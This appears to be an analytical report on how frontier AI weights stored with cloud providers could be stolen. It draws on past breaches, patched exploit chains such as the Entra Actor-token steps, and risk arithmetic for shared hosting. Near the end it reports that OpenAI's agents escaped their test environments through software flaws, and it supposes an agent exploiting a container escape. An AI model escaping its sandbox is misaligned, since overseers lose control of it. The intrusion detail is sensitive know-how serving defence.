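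Storm-0558 had a signing key, the secret key that a cloud provider's identity system uses to sign login tokens. The system issues a token when somebody logs in, and other services accept it in place of a password. They check the signature to tell real tokens from fakes, so anyone who holds the key can make tokens for other people's accounts. Storm-0558's key dated from 2016 and should have worked only for consumer accounts, but because of a flaw in how Exchange Online checked tokens, it also worked for company and government mailboxes. The group could therefore get into essentially any Exchange Online account in the world.

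The group used this power sparingly. It read email from 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, including those of the US Commerce Secretary and the US ambassador to China. It took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone and had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks.

Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021. Its staff replaced the keys for consumer accounts by hand, but stopped that year after the process contributed to a major outage. They had no automatic alerts about the age of active keys.

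The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. Its analysts had written an alert for unusual mailbox activity, and it went off in mid-June. The alert relied on a log that Microsoft supplied only with a premium licence, which few if any other victims had. Microsoft at first assumed that the intruders had stolen ordinary credentials or infected a device, and took ten days to discover that they were forging authentication tokens.

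Microsoft never established how the group got the key. It drew up 46 hypotheses, including a dishonest insider and a quantum computer, but didn't have the logs to determine which was right. In September 2023 it announced that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a file recording what was in a program's memory when it failed. It soon realised it had found no crash dump containing the key, but didn't correct the announcement until March 2024, after the Board had repeatedly asked about it. The Board considered an unexplained loss far more serious than an explained one, because the company can't know whether it has closed the route. The same reasoning would apply to a host that lost a key protecting weights.

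It is unclear whether the 2016 key could have given access to stored weights. Microsoft was confident that the group had used it only on Exchange Online, but the key could also have worked on other applications that trusted Microsoft's tokens. Stealing weights would have meant copying much more data. If each email averaged 100 kilobytes, 60,000 emails would total 6 gigabytes, and a terabyte of weights is more than 160 times as much.

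A larger theft is easier to detect only if somebody keeps the logs long enough. Microsoft's standard retention period was 30 days, and the Board heard that the intrusion may therefore have begun before 15 May, the start date Microsoft had published. Copying a terabyte at 1 megabit a second would take 93 days, so 30-day logs would never show the whole theft at once.

### The Russian intrusion into Microsoft's email

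In late November 2023, hackers from Russia's foreign intelligence service, whom Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard, got into the company's corporate email. They began by trying a few common passwords on many accounts, a technique called password spraying. One password worked on an old test account that had no second login step.

Microsoft (2024) explained in guidance for other defenders that the hackers made few attempts and sent them through home internet connections, so they looked like ordinary users. They used the test account to take over an old test application that still had high privileges in Microsoft's corporate systems. Through that application, they approved new applications of their own and gave these permission to read mailboxes.

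The hackers took emails and attachments from senior executives and from security and legal staff, apparently looking initially for what Microsoft knew about them. Microsoft's security team detected the attack on 12 January 2024, six or seven weeks after it started. In its first statement, Microsoft (2024) said it had no evidence that the hackers had reached customer environments, production systems, source code or AI systems.

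Microsoft revised the part about source code less than two months later. In March, Microsoft (2024) reported that the hackers had used information from the stolen emails to get into some of its source-code repositories and internal systems. It still had no evidence that they had compromised the customer-facing systems it hosts, but the hackers were trying to use secrets that some customers had emailed to Microsoft.

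This suggests how hackers could plausibly get from a host's email to a developer's weights. If an AI developer had emailed a storage credential to a Microsoft engineer who was helping to fix a fault, the hackers would have had the credential too, and the storage service would have treated them as the developer. Nothing published indicates that this happened. A developer can largely prevent it by never emailing credentials and by replacing any that somebody does send.

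The attack also shows that a state doesn't always need OC4 methods. The hackers got in by guessing the password to a forgotten account, a method RAND expects far weaker attackers to try. A second login step on that account would have blocked this route, though they might have found another.

Microsoft maintained that no vulnerability in its products had caused the attack. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief, disputed this. The Stack quoted him as saying that other companies had been breached through the same flaws in Microsoft's hosted login and email services. Stamos worked for SentinelOne, a Microsoft competitor, so he had a reason to press the point. The two accounts are partly compatible. Microsoft had misconfigured its own corporate accounts, as any customer might, but its software made the mistake very damaging by letting an old test application approve access to executives'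 mail.

### The theft from Capital One

In 2019, Paige Thompson stole the personal data of more than 100 million people that Capital One, a US bank, kept in Amazon's cloud. She had worked as an engineer at Amazon Web Services until 2016. According to SiliconANGLE's *Former AWS employee convicted in 2019 Capital One hack* (2022), prosecutors argued that she built a tool to search for misconfigured accounts and broke into those of more than 30 customers.

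Law Street Media's *Jury Finds Ex-Amazon Worker Guilty of Computer Access Crimes* describes the method. The tool looked for servers behind a badly configured web application firewall, a filter meant to block malicious requests, which let outside commands reach the server. Thompson sent commands that made the server return security credentials that could open the customer's stored data. She also used some victims' servers to mine cryptocurrency. Capital One alerted the FBI, which led to her arrest in July 2019, according to *Former Seattle tech worker convicted of wire fraud and computer intrusions* from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of Washington.

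The method used against Capital One would be easier to use on weights than the others described here. A server that runs a model needs permission to read the stored weights so that it can load them. A thief who can make the server reveal its credentials can therefore read the weights too. One capable person stole Capital One's data this way, so an OC2 attacker could steal a careless developer's weights. The fault was the customer's, and it belongs to *d* in the two-part model.

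Thompson had left Amazon three years earlier, and her tool searched for mistakes that anyone on the internet could have found. Her old job may have given her useful knowledge, but she didn't need inside access. It helped her more that Amazon's customers all used the same kind of servers and credentials, which let her search the whole cloud for one mistake. A thief attacking a developer's own data centre would have to study that system separately, although the developer might also make mistakes that Amazon's engineers would have prevented.

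The courts were fairly lenient. The Ninth Circuit vacated Thompson's original sentence in *USA v. Thompson* (2025), but CyberScoop reports that the trial judge imposed time served again, along with supervised release and $40.7 million in restitution. A developer shouldn't rely on the threat of prison to deter people who know how its host works.

### Flaws that could have exposed every customer

The most alarming failures in the record are ones that researchers found, apparently before any thief did. Microsoft's Entra ID is the login system that organisations use for Azure, for Microsoft's office software and for many other companies' services. Each organisation has its own section, called a tenant. In July 2025 the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema discovered that he could act as any user in almost any tenant in the world. Mollema (2025), in *One Token to rule them all*, gives the steps:

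1. The attacker requests an "Actor token" in a tenant of their own. Microsoft's services used these undocumented tokens to act on users' behalf when communicating with one another.
2. The attacker looks up the target's tenant number, which is public, and guesses the internal number of one of its users. These numbers ran in sequence, so guessing one took minutes to hours.
3. The attacker attaches the Actor token to an unsigned request in that user's name. An old interface called Azure AD Graph accepted it without properly checking which tenant the token came from.
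4. The attacker looks up the target's global administrators and repeats the trick as one of them.

A global administrator can grant themselves rights over anything the organisation keeps in Azure. The flaw could therefore have exposed an AI developer's weights stored there, and the developer could not have prevented the break-in. Actor tokens bypassed the login restrictions that customers set, lasted 24 hours and couldn't be revoked. Reading the directory left no trace in the victim's logs, and although changes were usually logged, they would have looked like the work of a real administrator.

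Stored weights would still have been unreadable if their encryption key was held outside Azure, but they could probably have been read if the key was in Azure's own key service, where the attacker posing as an administrator could have changed the permissions.

Leaving Azure would not necessarily have helped either. An attacker could have created an administrator account and used it to log in to any outside application connected to the victim's tenant. A developer that stored its weights on Amazon's cloud or in its own building would still have been exposed if its staff logged in to those systems through Microsoft. The flaw is strong evidence about Microsoft's identity system but weaker evidence against storing weights on Azure.

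Microsoft released a global fix three days after Mollema reported the problem, and its internal records showed no abuse. That is somewhat reassuring, but requests for Actor tokens generated no logs, so a careful spy might have left little evidence. Microsoft's government clouds for particular countries use their own signing keys, and Mollema thought it unlikely that an attacker could have crossed into them from the public cloud.

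A second flaw of this kind came to light in July 2026, in Microsoft's database service Azure Cosmos DB. It was found by researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company now owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Wiz's *CosmosEscape* describes how they wrote a query for their own database that escaped its restrictions and ran their code on a shared Microsoft server. That server had access to a signing key that could be used to fetch the password-like key of any Cosmos DB account, which gave full access to read and change the account's databases. The signing key also opened a directory of accounts, so an attacker could have looked up a particular company and gone straight to its data. Even databases that customers had cut off from the public network were exposed, because the compromised server enforced the separation.

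Developers keep weights as large files, normally in a storage service rather than a database, so the master key probably wouldn't have opened them directly. But Entra ID and several other Microsoft services store data in Cosmos DB, and somebody able to change that data might have found a way into customers' accounts. Wiz raised this possibility but didn't attempt it.

Microsoft blocked the attack path within 48 hours of Wiz's report in November 2025. It reviewed its access logs and found no unauthorised activity beyond the researchers' tests, but it did not finish replacing the underlying design until July 2026. InfoQ's *Wiz Discloses CosmosEscape, and Practitioners Debate What Customers Could Have Done* (2026) points out that customers could do very little in the meantime.

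Azure had already had similar problems in 2021. Two of the same Wiz researchers found another flaw in Cosmos DB, which exposed customers who had turned on a particular notebook feature, according to Microsoft (2021). Within weeks, researchers at Palo Alto Networks reported breaking out of a container and taking control of a cluster used by other Azure customers. Fox Business' *Microsoft warns Azure customers of flaw that could have permitted hackers access* quotes an outside specialist who called it the first attack on a cloud provider to use a container escape to control other accounts. If such a cluster had been serving a model, an attacker who controlled it could have accessed the weights.

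### Oracle in 2025 and the reports from 2026

A breach at Oracle, a smaller rival of the three hyperscalers, is much less informative. In March 2025 a hacker offered to sell records that supposedly came from Oracle Cloud's login servers. Oracle denied any breach of Oracle Cloud, and later told customers that a hacker had taken usernames from two obsolete servers. Around the same time, it was dealing with a separate intrusion into old servers at its health-records business. The Atlantic Council cites Oracle's 2025 communications as its example of how companies can refuse to acknowledge incidents when no policy requires them to.

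Oracle's description implied that weights on its current cloud were never in danger, but the hacker's implied that someone had gotten into a login system, which could have been as serious as the theft of Microsoft's key. Customers couldn't tell which description was right without information that only Oracle had.

The headlines from 2026 are hard to use as evidence about hosts. Hackers reportedly broke into an important US Air Force cloud platform (Deutscher, *Hackers reportedly breach key US Air Force cloud platform*, November 2026). *US Air Force cloud computing platform reportedly hacked in worrying cyberattack* (Fadilpašić, 2026) says the intrusion came to light during an attempt to upgrade the system. The platform is the Air Force's own, so the breach would count against a host only if the fault lay in any commercial cloud underneath it rather than in what the Air Force built.

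In August a hacker claimed to be selling 3.6 million employee records taken from the Azure accounts of McDonald's, Vodafone and others. *3.6M Azure Records Allegedly Stolen From Major Companies* (Abdullahi, 2026) found no confirmed breach, and TechRadar's *Millions of stolen records allegedly dumped online by mystery "Hatman" hacker* reported that some of the companies said the data was years old. Employee records don't contain weights, but they would help an attacker choose whom to phish.

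Another claim that month concerned CyrusOne, whose data centres Microsoft and Meta use. The ShinyHunters gang demanded $13 million and said it had taken contracts, 600 gigabytes of documents and diagrams of facilities, according to TechRadar's *ShinyHunters hackers claim to have hit data center provider*. Such diagrams could help someone plan a physical break-in. A developer that rents from a hyperscaler may therefore depend on the office security of a data centre company it has never dealt with.

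### Why counting breaches misleads

Microsoft has had many breaches, while most specialist GPU clouds have no publicly known ones. These counts don't show that the small clouds are safer, because large providers have far more customers. As a hypothetical example, if a provider with a million business customers had ten serious breaches in a decade and one with a thousand customers had one, the large provider would have ten times as many breaches but a hundredth as many per customer.

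Large providers also get more scrutiny. Researchers can win fame and money by breaking into Azure, and governments' email attracts highly skilled spies. SemiAnalysis's testers were among the few outsiders to look closely at the specialist clouds. At one of them, they used known weaknesses to get from one customer's environment into another's in an afternoon, while the Palo Alto team needed several months to do something similar at Azure in 2021. The specialist cloud took a few months to fix its flaw, whereas Microsoft had temporary or full fixes for the Entra and Cosmos DB flaws within three days. These are only a few cases, and the researchers had different methods and aims, but they suggest that tenant isolation is harder to break at large providers and that they fix flaws in it faster.

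The rate per customer, by contrast, can understate the risk to the customers attackers most want to reach. Storm-0558 could have read almost any mailbox on Exchange Online and chose those of 22 organisations. The danger was tiny for an average customer but large for a government department dealing with China, because the group was looking for such departments' mail. A frontier AI developer is much more like the State Department than like an average customer. If a state obtains a key that gives access to every customer's data, it will probably pick the few targets it wants most, and valuable weights could well be among them.

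States carried out the intrusions described here that got through Microsoft's own defences and took other people's secrets, while Thompson, working alone, needed her victims to make a mistake. This fits the view that a hyperscaler protects well against criminals as long as the customer configures its account properly. But a small sample of detected cases can't show how many states have tried and failed, or succeeded without anyone noticing.

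### What providers don't have to disclose

The public record leaves out an unknown number of flaws. If customers don't have to patch a flaw themselves, Microsoft and Google each promise to give it a public identifier, called a CVE, only if the company considers it critical. The Board wanted providers to disclose all such flaws.

Microsoft disclosed its two worst recent flaws unevenly. The Entra flaw got a CVE, with the maximum severity of 10 in MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241* (2025). But Microsoft's notice called it a privilege flaw that required no action by customers, and SecurityWeek complained that this disguised a far greater threat. Readers learned what the flaw could do only when Mollema published his account two weeks later. The Cosmos DB flaw got no CVE, according to Expert Insights' *Cosmos DB Flaw Put Every Database On The Service At Risk*, even though it gave access to every database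 on the service. Microsoft also didn't say how many customers it could have affected, as Claims Journal's *Cyber Firm Wiz Says Flaw Could Have Led to Mass Exposure* (2026) notes.

A flaw without a CVE identifier can't be listed in the US cybersecurity agency CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used, which had 1,551 entries as of March 2026. The Atlantic Council also points out that nobody systematically checks whether a flaw in one provider's cloud exists in the others. An AI developer comparing hosts therefore has to rely on what each host chose to publish and what outsiders happened to find, which will make a provider that discloses more look worse.

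The Review Board interviewed 20 organisations and experts and got Microsoft to admit that it had no evidence for its crash-dump explanation. Without those questions, customers might still believe that Microsoft had found and closed the route to its signing key. The US government dissolved the Board in early 2025, so nobody investigated Oracle's incidents that spring or the Entra and Cosmos DB flaws in the same way. The Atlantic Council wants Congress to restore the Board with enough staff and the power to compel evidence.

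Companies other than large cloud providers also keep breaches secret. OpenAI, for example, did not publicly disclose that an intruder had gotten into its staff forum. Undisclosed breaches make hosts look safer than they are, and this effect is probably largest for the hosts that few people study.

### Whether Microsoft is weaker than Amazon and Google

People who follow cloud security often say that Microsoft has worse security than its rivals. The best evidence for this comes from the Cyber Safety Review Board, which spoke to all the major US providers. It called the 2023 intrusion "preventable", judged Microsoft's security culture inadequate and found that other providers had controls that Microsoft lacked.

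| Control | Microsoft's system for consumer accounts in 2023 | What another provider did |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a record of every token issued, so that forgeries stand out | Accepted tokens that Microsoft had never issued | Google relied on such records as far as possible |
| Replacing signing keys automatically and often | Staff replaced keys by hand, and stopped in 2021 | Google automated this where it could |
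| Limiting what one key can open | One key signed for all consumer accounts and, through the flaw, for organisations too | Amazon gave each customer separate keys for its users and roles; Oracle gave each customer its own key pair |
| Tying a credential to one request | Whoever held a token could use it | Amazon signed each request so that it authorised only that action |

The Board thought that any of its recommended controls would have helped to prevent, limit or detect the intrusion. It also noted that Google had reworked its identity system after Operation Aurora, a 2009 Chinese campaign that broke into Google and more than two dozen other companies. Google has linked Storm-0558 to the group behind Aurora. Google's better design followed a serious breach, and Microsoft had more than a decade to learn from the same attack.

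The later flaws at Microsoft look similar. In 2024 the Board recommended narrower keys and better records of tokens. A year later, Actor tokens still worked across customers and left no record when Microsoft issued them. Later in 2025, a single key still opened every Cosmos DB account. CrowdStrike's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Microsoft disclosed and fixed another critical flaw in the service that issues Entra's tokens, which could have let an outsider impersonate users. Heavy scrutiny can explain why people keep finding flaws at Microsoft, but it less easily explains why several of them gave one key or token such broad access.

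There are reasons to be cautious about comparing Microsoft with the other providers. The Board investigated Microsoft after a breach, with access to the details of what went wrong, but its account of Amazon, Google and Oracle relies on what those companies said in briefings. A full investigation might have found old keys at those companies too. Microsoft also runs email and logins for many governments, so it has to defend some of the most attractive targets. Some of Microsoft's critics have ties to competitors. Wiz now belongs to Alphabet, and Stamos worked for a rival. But Microsoft confirmed what Wiz found, and Mollema's account doesn't depend on either company.

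The claim holds up for identity and keys, where Microsoft was behind Amazon and Google in 2023 and the problem apparently lasted at least into 2025. There is no comparable evidence about the three companies' buildings, servers or virtualization layers, and no evidence here on whether Amazon or Google is more secure. Amazon's record looks cleanest here partly because the Capital One theft resulted from a customer's mistake, and perhaps also because Amazon doesn't pay for public reports of flaws in its cloud.

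The difference between providers matters most when the attacker trying to steal weights is a state, which might obtain a provider's signing key where a criminal gang is unlikely to. A developer worried about that has a fair reason to prefer Amazon or Google to Microsoft, or at least to keep its encryption keys and administrator logins outside Microsoft's systems.

### The absence of a known theft of weights

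There is still no public case of anyone stealing a frontier model's weights from a large cloud provider, and the accounts of the 2026 incidents described here don't mention one.

The absence of known thefts is weak evidence that the risk is low, because there hasn't been much time for a theft to happen. Suppose five developers have each kept frontier weights on hyperscalers for four years without a known theft, for a total of 20 developer-years. If the annual risk per developer were 13.9%, the chance of no thefts in that time would be 0.861^20, or about 5%. So at the usual 5% significance level, this record doesn't rule out an annual risk of nearly 14%. If only half of all thefts became public, it wouldn't rule out 28%. The true risk may be far lower, but the record is too short to establish that.

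The lack of public reports of weight theft is decent evidence against theft by criminals but very weak evidence against theft by a state. A criminal would probably try to sell the weights or demand a ransom, and a prankster would post them online, but a spy service would keep quiet. Suppose somebody puts the chance of a past theft at 10% before looking at the record. If nine in ten such thefts would have become public, the lack of reports lowers that chance to 1.1%. If only two in ten would have, the chance falls only to 8.2%.

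Experience with large cloud providers supports the lower figure for states. Microsoft learned of the Storm-0558 intrusion from a customer that had paid extra for a log and written its own alert. A developer that monitors its own outgoing traffic would be somewhat more likely to notice the theft of its weights than most victims were to notice the theft of their emails.

The same doubts apply to a developer's own data centre, where a theft may also be easier to keep secret. A cloud provider that discovers a theft will usually have to tell the developer whose weights were stolen, so at least two companies will know. If the weights are stolen from the developer's own data centre, the developer may be the only company that knows, and it has a strong incentive to keep quiet before a funding round or share sale.

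## When one provider's failure exposes several developers

A stolen signing key or a flaw in a provider's login system can expose several AI developers, because the leading developers rent from the same few providers. Anthropic and OpenAI also each rent from several providers, which gives a thief more places to try.

### Who shares a host

Amazon is Anthropic's main cloud provider. In April 2026, Anthropic committed to spending more than $100 billion over ten years on Amazon's technologies, and it was already using over a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips to train and serve Claude. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic (2026) had agreed to take multiple gigawatts of Google's TPU chips from 2027. In November 2025, Anthropic (2025) committed to buying $30 billion of Azure capacity from Microsoft.

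In May 2026 Anthropic took all the computing capacity at Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre, mainly to serve more subscribers, according to Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*. Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* reports that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said the company had already moved the training of its own AI models to another site, Colossus 2.

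OpenAI used to depend much more on one host. Until April 2026, Microsoft was the only cloud provider that could offer OpenAI's API (SiliconANGLE, 2026). An amended agreement that month lets OpenAI sell all its products through any cloud (Microsoft, 2026; OpenAI, *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*). OpenAI already had deals with Amazon and Google by then (Foley, 2026). In February 2026, it had added $100 billion over eight years to its existing $38 billion Amazon deal, according to index.vn.

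| Developer | Host | Date | Stated use | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amazon | 20 April 2026 | Training and customer service | Anthropic |
| Anthropic | Google, partly through Broadcom | 6 April 2026 | Training and customer service | Anthropic |
| Anthropic | Microsoft | 18 November 2025 | Customer service; training not mentioned | Anthropic |
| Anthropic | SpaceX | 6 May 2026 | Customer service | Anthropic |
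| Anthropic | Fluidstack, a specialist cloud | November 2025 | Not stated | Anthropic |
| OpenAI | Microsoft | 27 April 2026 | Customer service; training not mentioned | Microsoft |
| OpenAI | Amazon | February 2026 | Customer service; training not mentioned | index.vn |
| OpenAI | Google | Before 27 April 2026 | Not stated | Foley |
| SpaceX | Its own Colossus 2 | May 2026 | Training | Morningstar |

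The table shows which developers have agreed to rent from which providers, but not which providers hold which weights. For example, Claude models offered in Foundry, Microsoft's catalogue of AI models, run either on Azure or on Anthropic's infrastructure, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*. In November 2026, Azure ran only some of the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models. Customers could also buy access to Opus 4.6, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 through Microsoft, but those models ran on Anthropic's infrastructure, which may include machines rented from another host. Their appearance in Microsoft's catalogue is therefore not evidence that Microsoft's data centres held their weights.

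Amazon's and Google's catalogues are better evidence. Through those, Claude runs in the customer's own section of the provider's cloud, according to InfoQ (2026).

The make of a chip doesn't identify its host either. Google Cloud (2026) says that Anthropic will get some of its new capacity through Google's cloud and some as Google-built chips supplied by Broadcom. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes a separate company that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. A Google chip in another company's building would still have any flaw in Google's hardware, but a thief would have to get past that company's guards and login system instead of Google's.

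Microsoft may also have as much access as before, even though OpenAI can now use other clouds. Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. It isn't clear from the announcements whether Microsoft keeps copies of the weights under that licence, but if it does, serving OpenAI's customers from Amazon wouldn't remove those copies from Microsoft's systems.

Anthropic's spending commitments suggest that it will share hosts with other developers for a long time. According to its amended filing for a stock-market listing, it owes its three big hosts fixed minimum sums even if it leaves the capacity unused: Microsoft is due $44.9 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Google $121.3 billion (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). An earlier draft of the filing also listed up to $86 billion for two specialist clouds, Nscale and Lambda (Parekh, 2026,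 *AI*). If Anthropic puts weights on all five clouds, their security will depend on some of the world's largest security teams and some much smaller ones.

### One host or four

An example with invented figures separates the effect of sharing a host from the effect of using several hosts. Suppose there are four developers, and each host independently has a 1% chance per year of a failure that lets a thief take the weights of every developer on it.

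If each of the four developers has its own host, the chance that at least one loses its weights is 1 − 0.99^4, or 3.9%, and the chance that all four do is 0.01^4, or one in 100 million. If all four share one host, there is a 1% chance that they all lose their weights and a 99% chance that none does.

Sharing a host makes thefts rarer, but each theft affects more developers. The average number of losses is the same either way, at 4 × 0.01 = 0.04 a year, or one developer losing its weights every 25 years.

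Using more hosts raises the average number of losses, because a thief needs only one copy of the weights. If each host has a 1% chance of being breached in a given year, a developer with weights on three hosts has a 1 − 0.99^3, or 3.0%, chance of losing them that year. With four such developers, the average rises to 0.12 losses a year, or about one every eight years.

| Arrangement | At least one developer loses its weights | All four do | Average losses a year |
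|---|---|---|---|
| Each has one host to itself | 3.9% | 1 in 100 million | 0.04 |
| All share one host | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.04 |
| Each has three hosts to itself | 11.4% | About 1 in 1.3 million | 0.12 |
| All share the same three hosts | 3.0% | 3.0% | 0.12 |

The real market looks most like the last row, since Anthropic and OpenAI both have deals with all three hyperscalers. That arrangement has the highest chance of a loss that hits every developer, at 3.0%, and its average loss is three times that of a single shared host. If the hosts share weaknesses, the 3.0% falls towards 1%, but not below it.

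Developers still have good reasons to use several hosts. If each of three hosts is down 1% of the time, independently of the others, all three are down together only one millionth of the time, so a service that can run on any one of them would almost never stop completely. Anthropic says that its range of chips gives customers "greater resilience", and an analyst told Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* that its many suppliers leave it more room for error if new data centres open late. Both statements are about having enough working machines. Each added host makes a complete outage less likely, but it also makes theft more likely, because a thief has to succeed at only one host.

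A developer can get some of the benefit without tripling the risk to its best model by keeping that model on one host and putting older or smaller ones on the others. In the example, the best model would face a 1% risk instead of 3.0%. Azure's list of Claude models fits this pattern, though Anthropic says in *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* that it aims to offer the same models under both hosting options over time. If it does, Fable's weights or those of its successors will go to Azure too.

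### Whether losing four models is worse than losing one

Equal averages don't settle which arrangement is safer, because losing four models at once may do more or less than four times the harm of losing one. Let *H* be the harm from losing all four, counting the harm from losing one as 1. With four separate hosts, the expected harm is about 0.04 a year, since simultaneous losses are so rare. With one shared host that fails with probability *q*, it is *qH*. The shared host is therefore at least as good if

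*q* ≤ 0.04 / *H*

If *H* is 4, the shared host only needs to match the 1% risk of each separate host. If *H* is 8, it must reduce its risk to 0.5%, and if *H* is 20, to 0.2%, a fifth of the risk at each separate host.

A government trying to keep its country's AI ahead of a rival's might well put *H* above 4. If the rival steals one developer's model, the other three may still have better ones, but a theft from all four would erase the lead at once. For a government worried about a criminal gang getting an unrestricted model, *H* may be closer to 1 or 2, because the gang can already do most of what it wants with the first model, and three more of similar ability add little. At an *H* of 2, the shared host could have a 2% risk of theft, twice that of each of the others, without increasing the expected harm.

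The case against concentration is strongest for theft by states, which is also where there is the least evidence that hyperscalers are safer. SemiAnalysis's tests make it quite plausible that a hyperscaler is five times as safe as a badly run specialist cloud against one competent hacker, but nobody has published evidence that would support such an estimate against an intelligence service.

### Stronger attackers for a richer target

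These examples keep the 1% fixed however many developers use the host, but in practice it may rise as the host stores more valuable weights. Suppose an attack costs $10 million, the most that RAND allows for an OC4 operation, and has a 5% chance of success. If each model is worth $100 million to the attacker, attacking a host with one model has an expected gain of $5 million, which doesn't cover the cost. With four models on the host, the expected gain is $20 million, so the attack becomes worthwhile.

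States can run few OC5 operations, so they have to choose their targets. A login system that protects several frontier models is a more attractive target than one that protects a single model. Attackers could also steal more than the weights. The Atlantic Council notes that AI developers also keep training data, unpublished research methods and settings for further training in the cloud.

A hyperscaler is already an extremely attractive target because it holds governments' email and banks' records. An intelligence service that wants those will attack whether or not there are AI models to steal, so hosting one more developer probably changes its plans very little. Hosting another developer should matter more at a specialist cloud with few other customers worth attacking. If Anthropic and OpenAI both rented from the same small provider, their weights could make it a target for states when it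 had previously interested mainly criminals.

Sharing a host also gives more people a chance to notice an attack. If each developer has a 30% chance of spotting an intruder within a month, a thief who goes after four of them has a 76% chance of being caught, provided the developers notice independently and tell the host. In the Storm-0558 attack, the State Department's alert led Microsoft to the other victims. A careful thief could respond by taking only one or two models, which would make a shared failure less damaging than the table suggests.

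### Flaws that every host has in common

Four separate hosts aren't fully independent, because they run much of the same software. Most AI clouds use NVIDIA's chips, for example, and a program packaged in a container usually needs NVIDIA's Container Toolkit to use them. Part of this toolkit runs outside the container, with high privileges on the machine. In July 2025 Wiz disclosed a flaw (CVE-2025-23266) that let a malicious container escape by running its own code with those privileges. The Atlantic Council cites it as a flaw in popular software that affected customers whichever provider they had chosen.

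NVIDIA released a fixed version, but some providers didn't install it. When Nanos and colleagues tested specialist clouds in 2026, they could still use the flaw at several of them to escape from a container and take full control of the virtual machine around it. They tested for the flaw only with a harmless program of their own and didn't try to break out of the virtual machine. They don't say how many providers had the flaw.

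The damage the escape could do depends on what lies outside the container. If the provider gives each customer a separate virtual machine, the intruder controls only a machine that the customer was already renting. If the provider separates customers on a server only with containers, the intruder could reach other customers' data, including any weights loaded there. The testers found the container-only platforms much less secure for this reason. An OC2 attacker could use this flaw because the fix and a public description have been available for more than a year.

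A large developer that rents whole machines doesn't share them with other customers, but the developer, rather than the provider, may then have to update the toolkit. The flaw would become part of *d*, the developer's share of the risk, and would be the same in the developer's own data centre. An intruder would have to get a malicious container onto the developer's machines to exploit the flaw, perhaps through a supplier's software. An AI agent running in a researcher's container could also exploit it, much as OpenAI's agents used flaws in other software to escape their test environments.

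Machines with Amazon's or Google's chips don't need NVIDIA's toolkit, so Anthropic could in principle respond to a flaw like this by taking its NVIDIA machines offline and serving customers from the others. But using several kinds of chip raises the risk of theft, because each comes with its own software, and a serious flaw in any of it could expose a full copy of the weights.

Patching has the same problem. Suppose one host installs an urgent fix after a day, another after ten days and another after 30. A developer that uses only the fastest host is vulnerable for one day, but a developer that uses all three is vulnerable for 30. Nanos and colleagues recommend that specialist clouds join an NVIDIA programme that tells members about flaws before they are made public, so that the clouds can have the fix ready. Early notice matters more now that open-weight AI models can help turn a public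 description of a flaw into a working attack. The testers used such models for some of their demonstrations, but when they looked for signs of a general surge in newly reported flaws, they mostly didn't find one.

Hosts can also make the same mistake separately. The Atlantic Council cites research that found similar flaws in cloud services built independently by different companies, because the services relied on the same open-source software or a similar design. Participants in a cloud hacking competition run by Wiz found more than 11 flaws in open-source code that many clouds use. Wiz also backs a public database of cloud flaws, but providers don't have to contribute to it. A developer that hears about a flaw at one of its hosts therefore has to ask the others whether they have it too.

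Flaws shared by several hosts weaken the case for keeping developers on separate ones. Suppose four developers each use a different host, and each host has a 1% risk of theft. If those risks are independent, the chance that all four developers lose their weights is one in 100 million. If instead a fifth of each host's risk comes from flaws that all four hosts share, and a thief who finds one uses it everywhere before anybody can fix it, the chance is about 0.2%. Using separate hosts then makes losing all four sets of weights five times less likely than sharing one host with a 1% risk, rather than a million times less likely.

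### How far one failure spreads

Defenders of large clouds can reasonably object that the example exaggerates, because most failures at a host would expose only one customer or a few. Someone who steals an Anthropic engineer's password gets into Anthropic's account but not OpenAI's. If each developer's stored weights have their own encryption key, a thief with one key can read only that developer's weights. If each developer rents whole machines, an intruder who escapes from a virtual machine doesn't gain access to other customers. A dishonest technician can reach only the machines in one building.

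Suppose that each of four developers on a shared host still faces a total risk of 1%, but only a tenth of that risk comes from failures that expose all of them. The chance that all four lose their weights falls from 1% to about 0.1%, and the chance that at least one does rises to 3.6%. The risks are then similar to those of using separate hosts, except for the 0.1% chance that one failure exposes all four.

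That remainder is mostly failures in the systems that create and check the separation between customers, such as Microsoft's stolen signing key and the Entra ID flaw. Separate accounts and separate encryption keys in the host's own key service do little to stop an outsider who can impersonate staff at almost any customer.

Giving each developer separate hardware does not remove every shared risk. Several of the specialist clouds' faults were in systems that served every customer, such as monitoring, network settings and the software that assigns work to machines. A provider with one administrator key for all its servers can lose control of all of them at once, even if no two customers share a machine. A malicious update to a host's firmware would reach many customers' machines. An executive who wanted several developers' weights could give orders to staff in more than one building.

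These attacks would mostly come from a state or from the host itself. A criminal gang is more likely to exploit one developer's careless settings, and in that case separate accounts and machines protect the other developers. A developer choosing between a hyperscaler and a small cloud should therefore ask what a single stolen credential could open. A host that can't answer probably has a key that opens everything. A good answer would be that each customer has separate keys, as at Amazon.

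Developers can also create a common point of failure themselves. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic has built software that assigns work to chips across its cloud providers. The software lowers costs and reduces dependence on any one supplier. Anthropic hasn't published what permissions it has, but if it can start a model at every host, an intruder who took it over might be able to have the weights sent to whichever host was easiest to steal from. Keeping the hosts separate would then do little to protect the weights.

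Anthropic is also trying to depend less on hosts that compete with it. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, it will lease data centres that outside partners build and manage, for $125.2 billion over five years. Weights in these buildings could be out of reach of a thief who had broken into a hyperscaler's login system, as long as Anthropic didn't use that system for its own staff. The partners' technicians would still have to be trustworthy. To make theft less likely, the new buildings would have to replace some of the existing rented sites, not just add to them.

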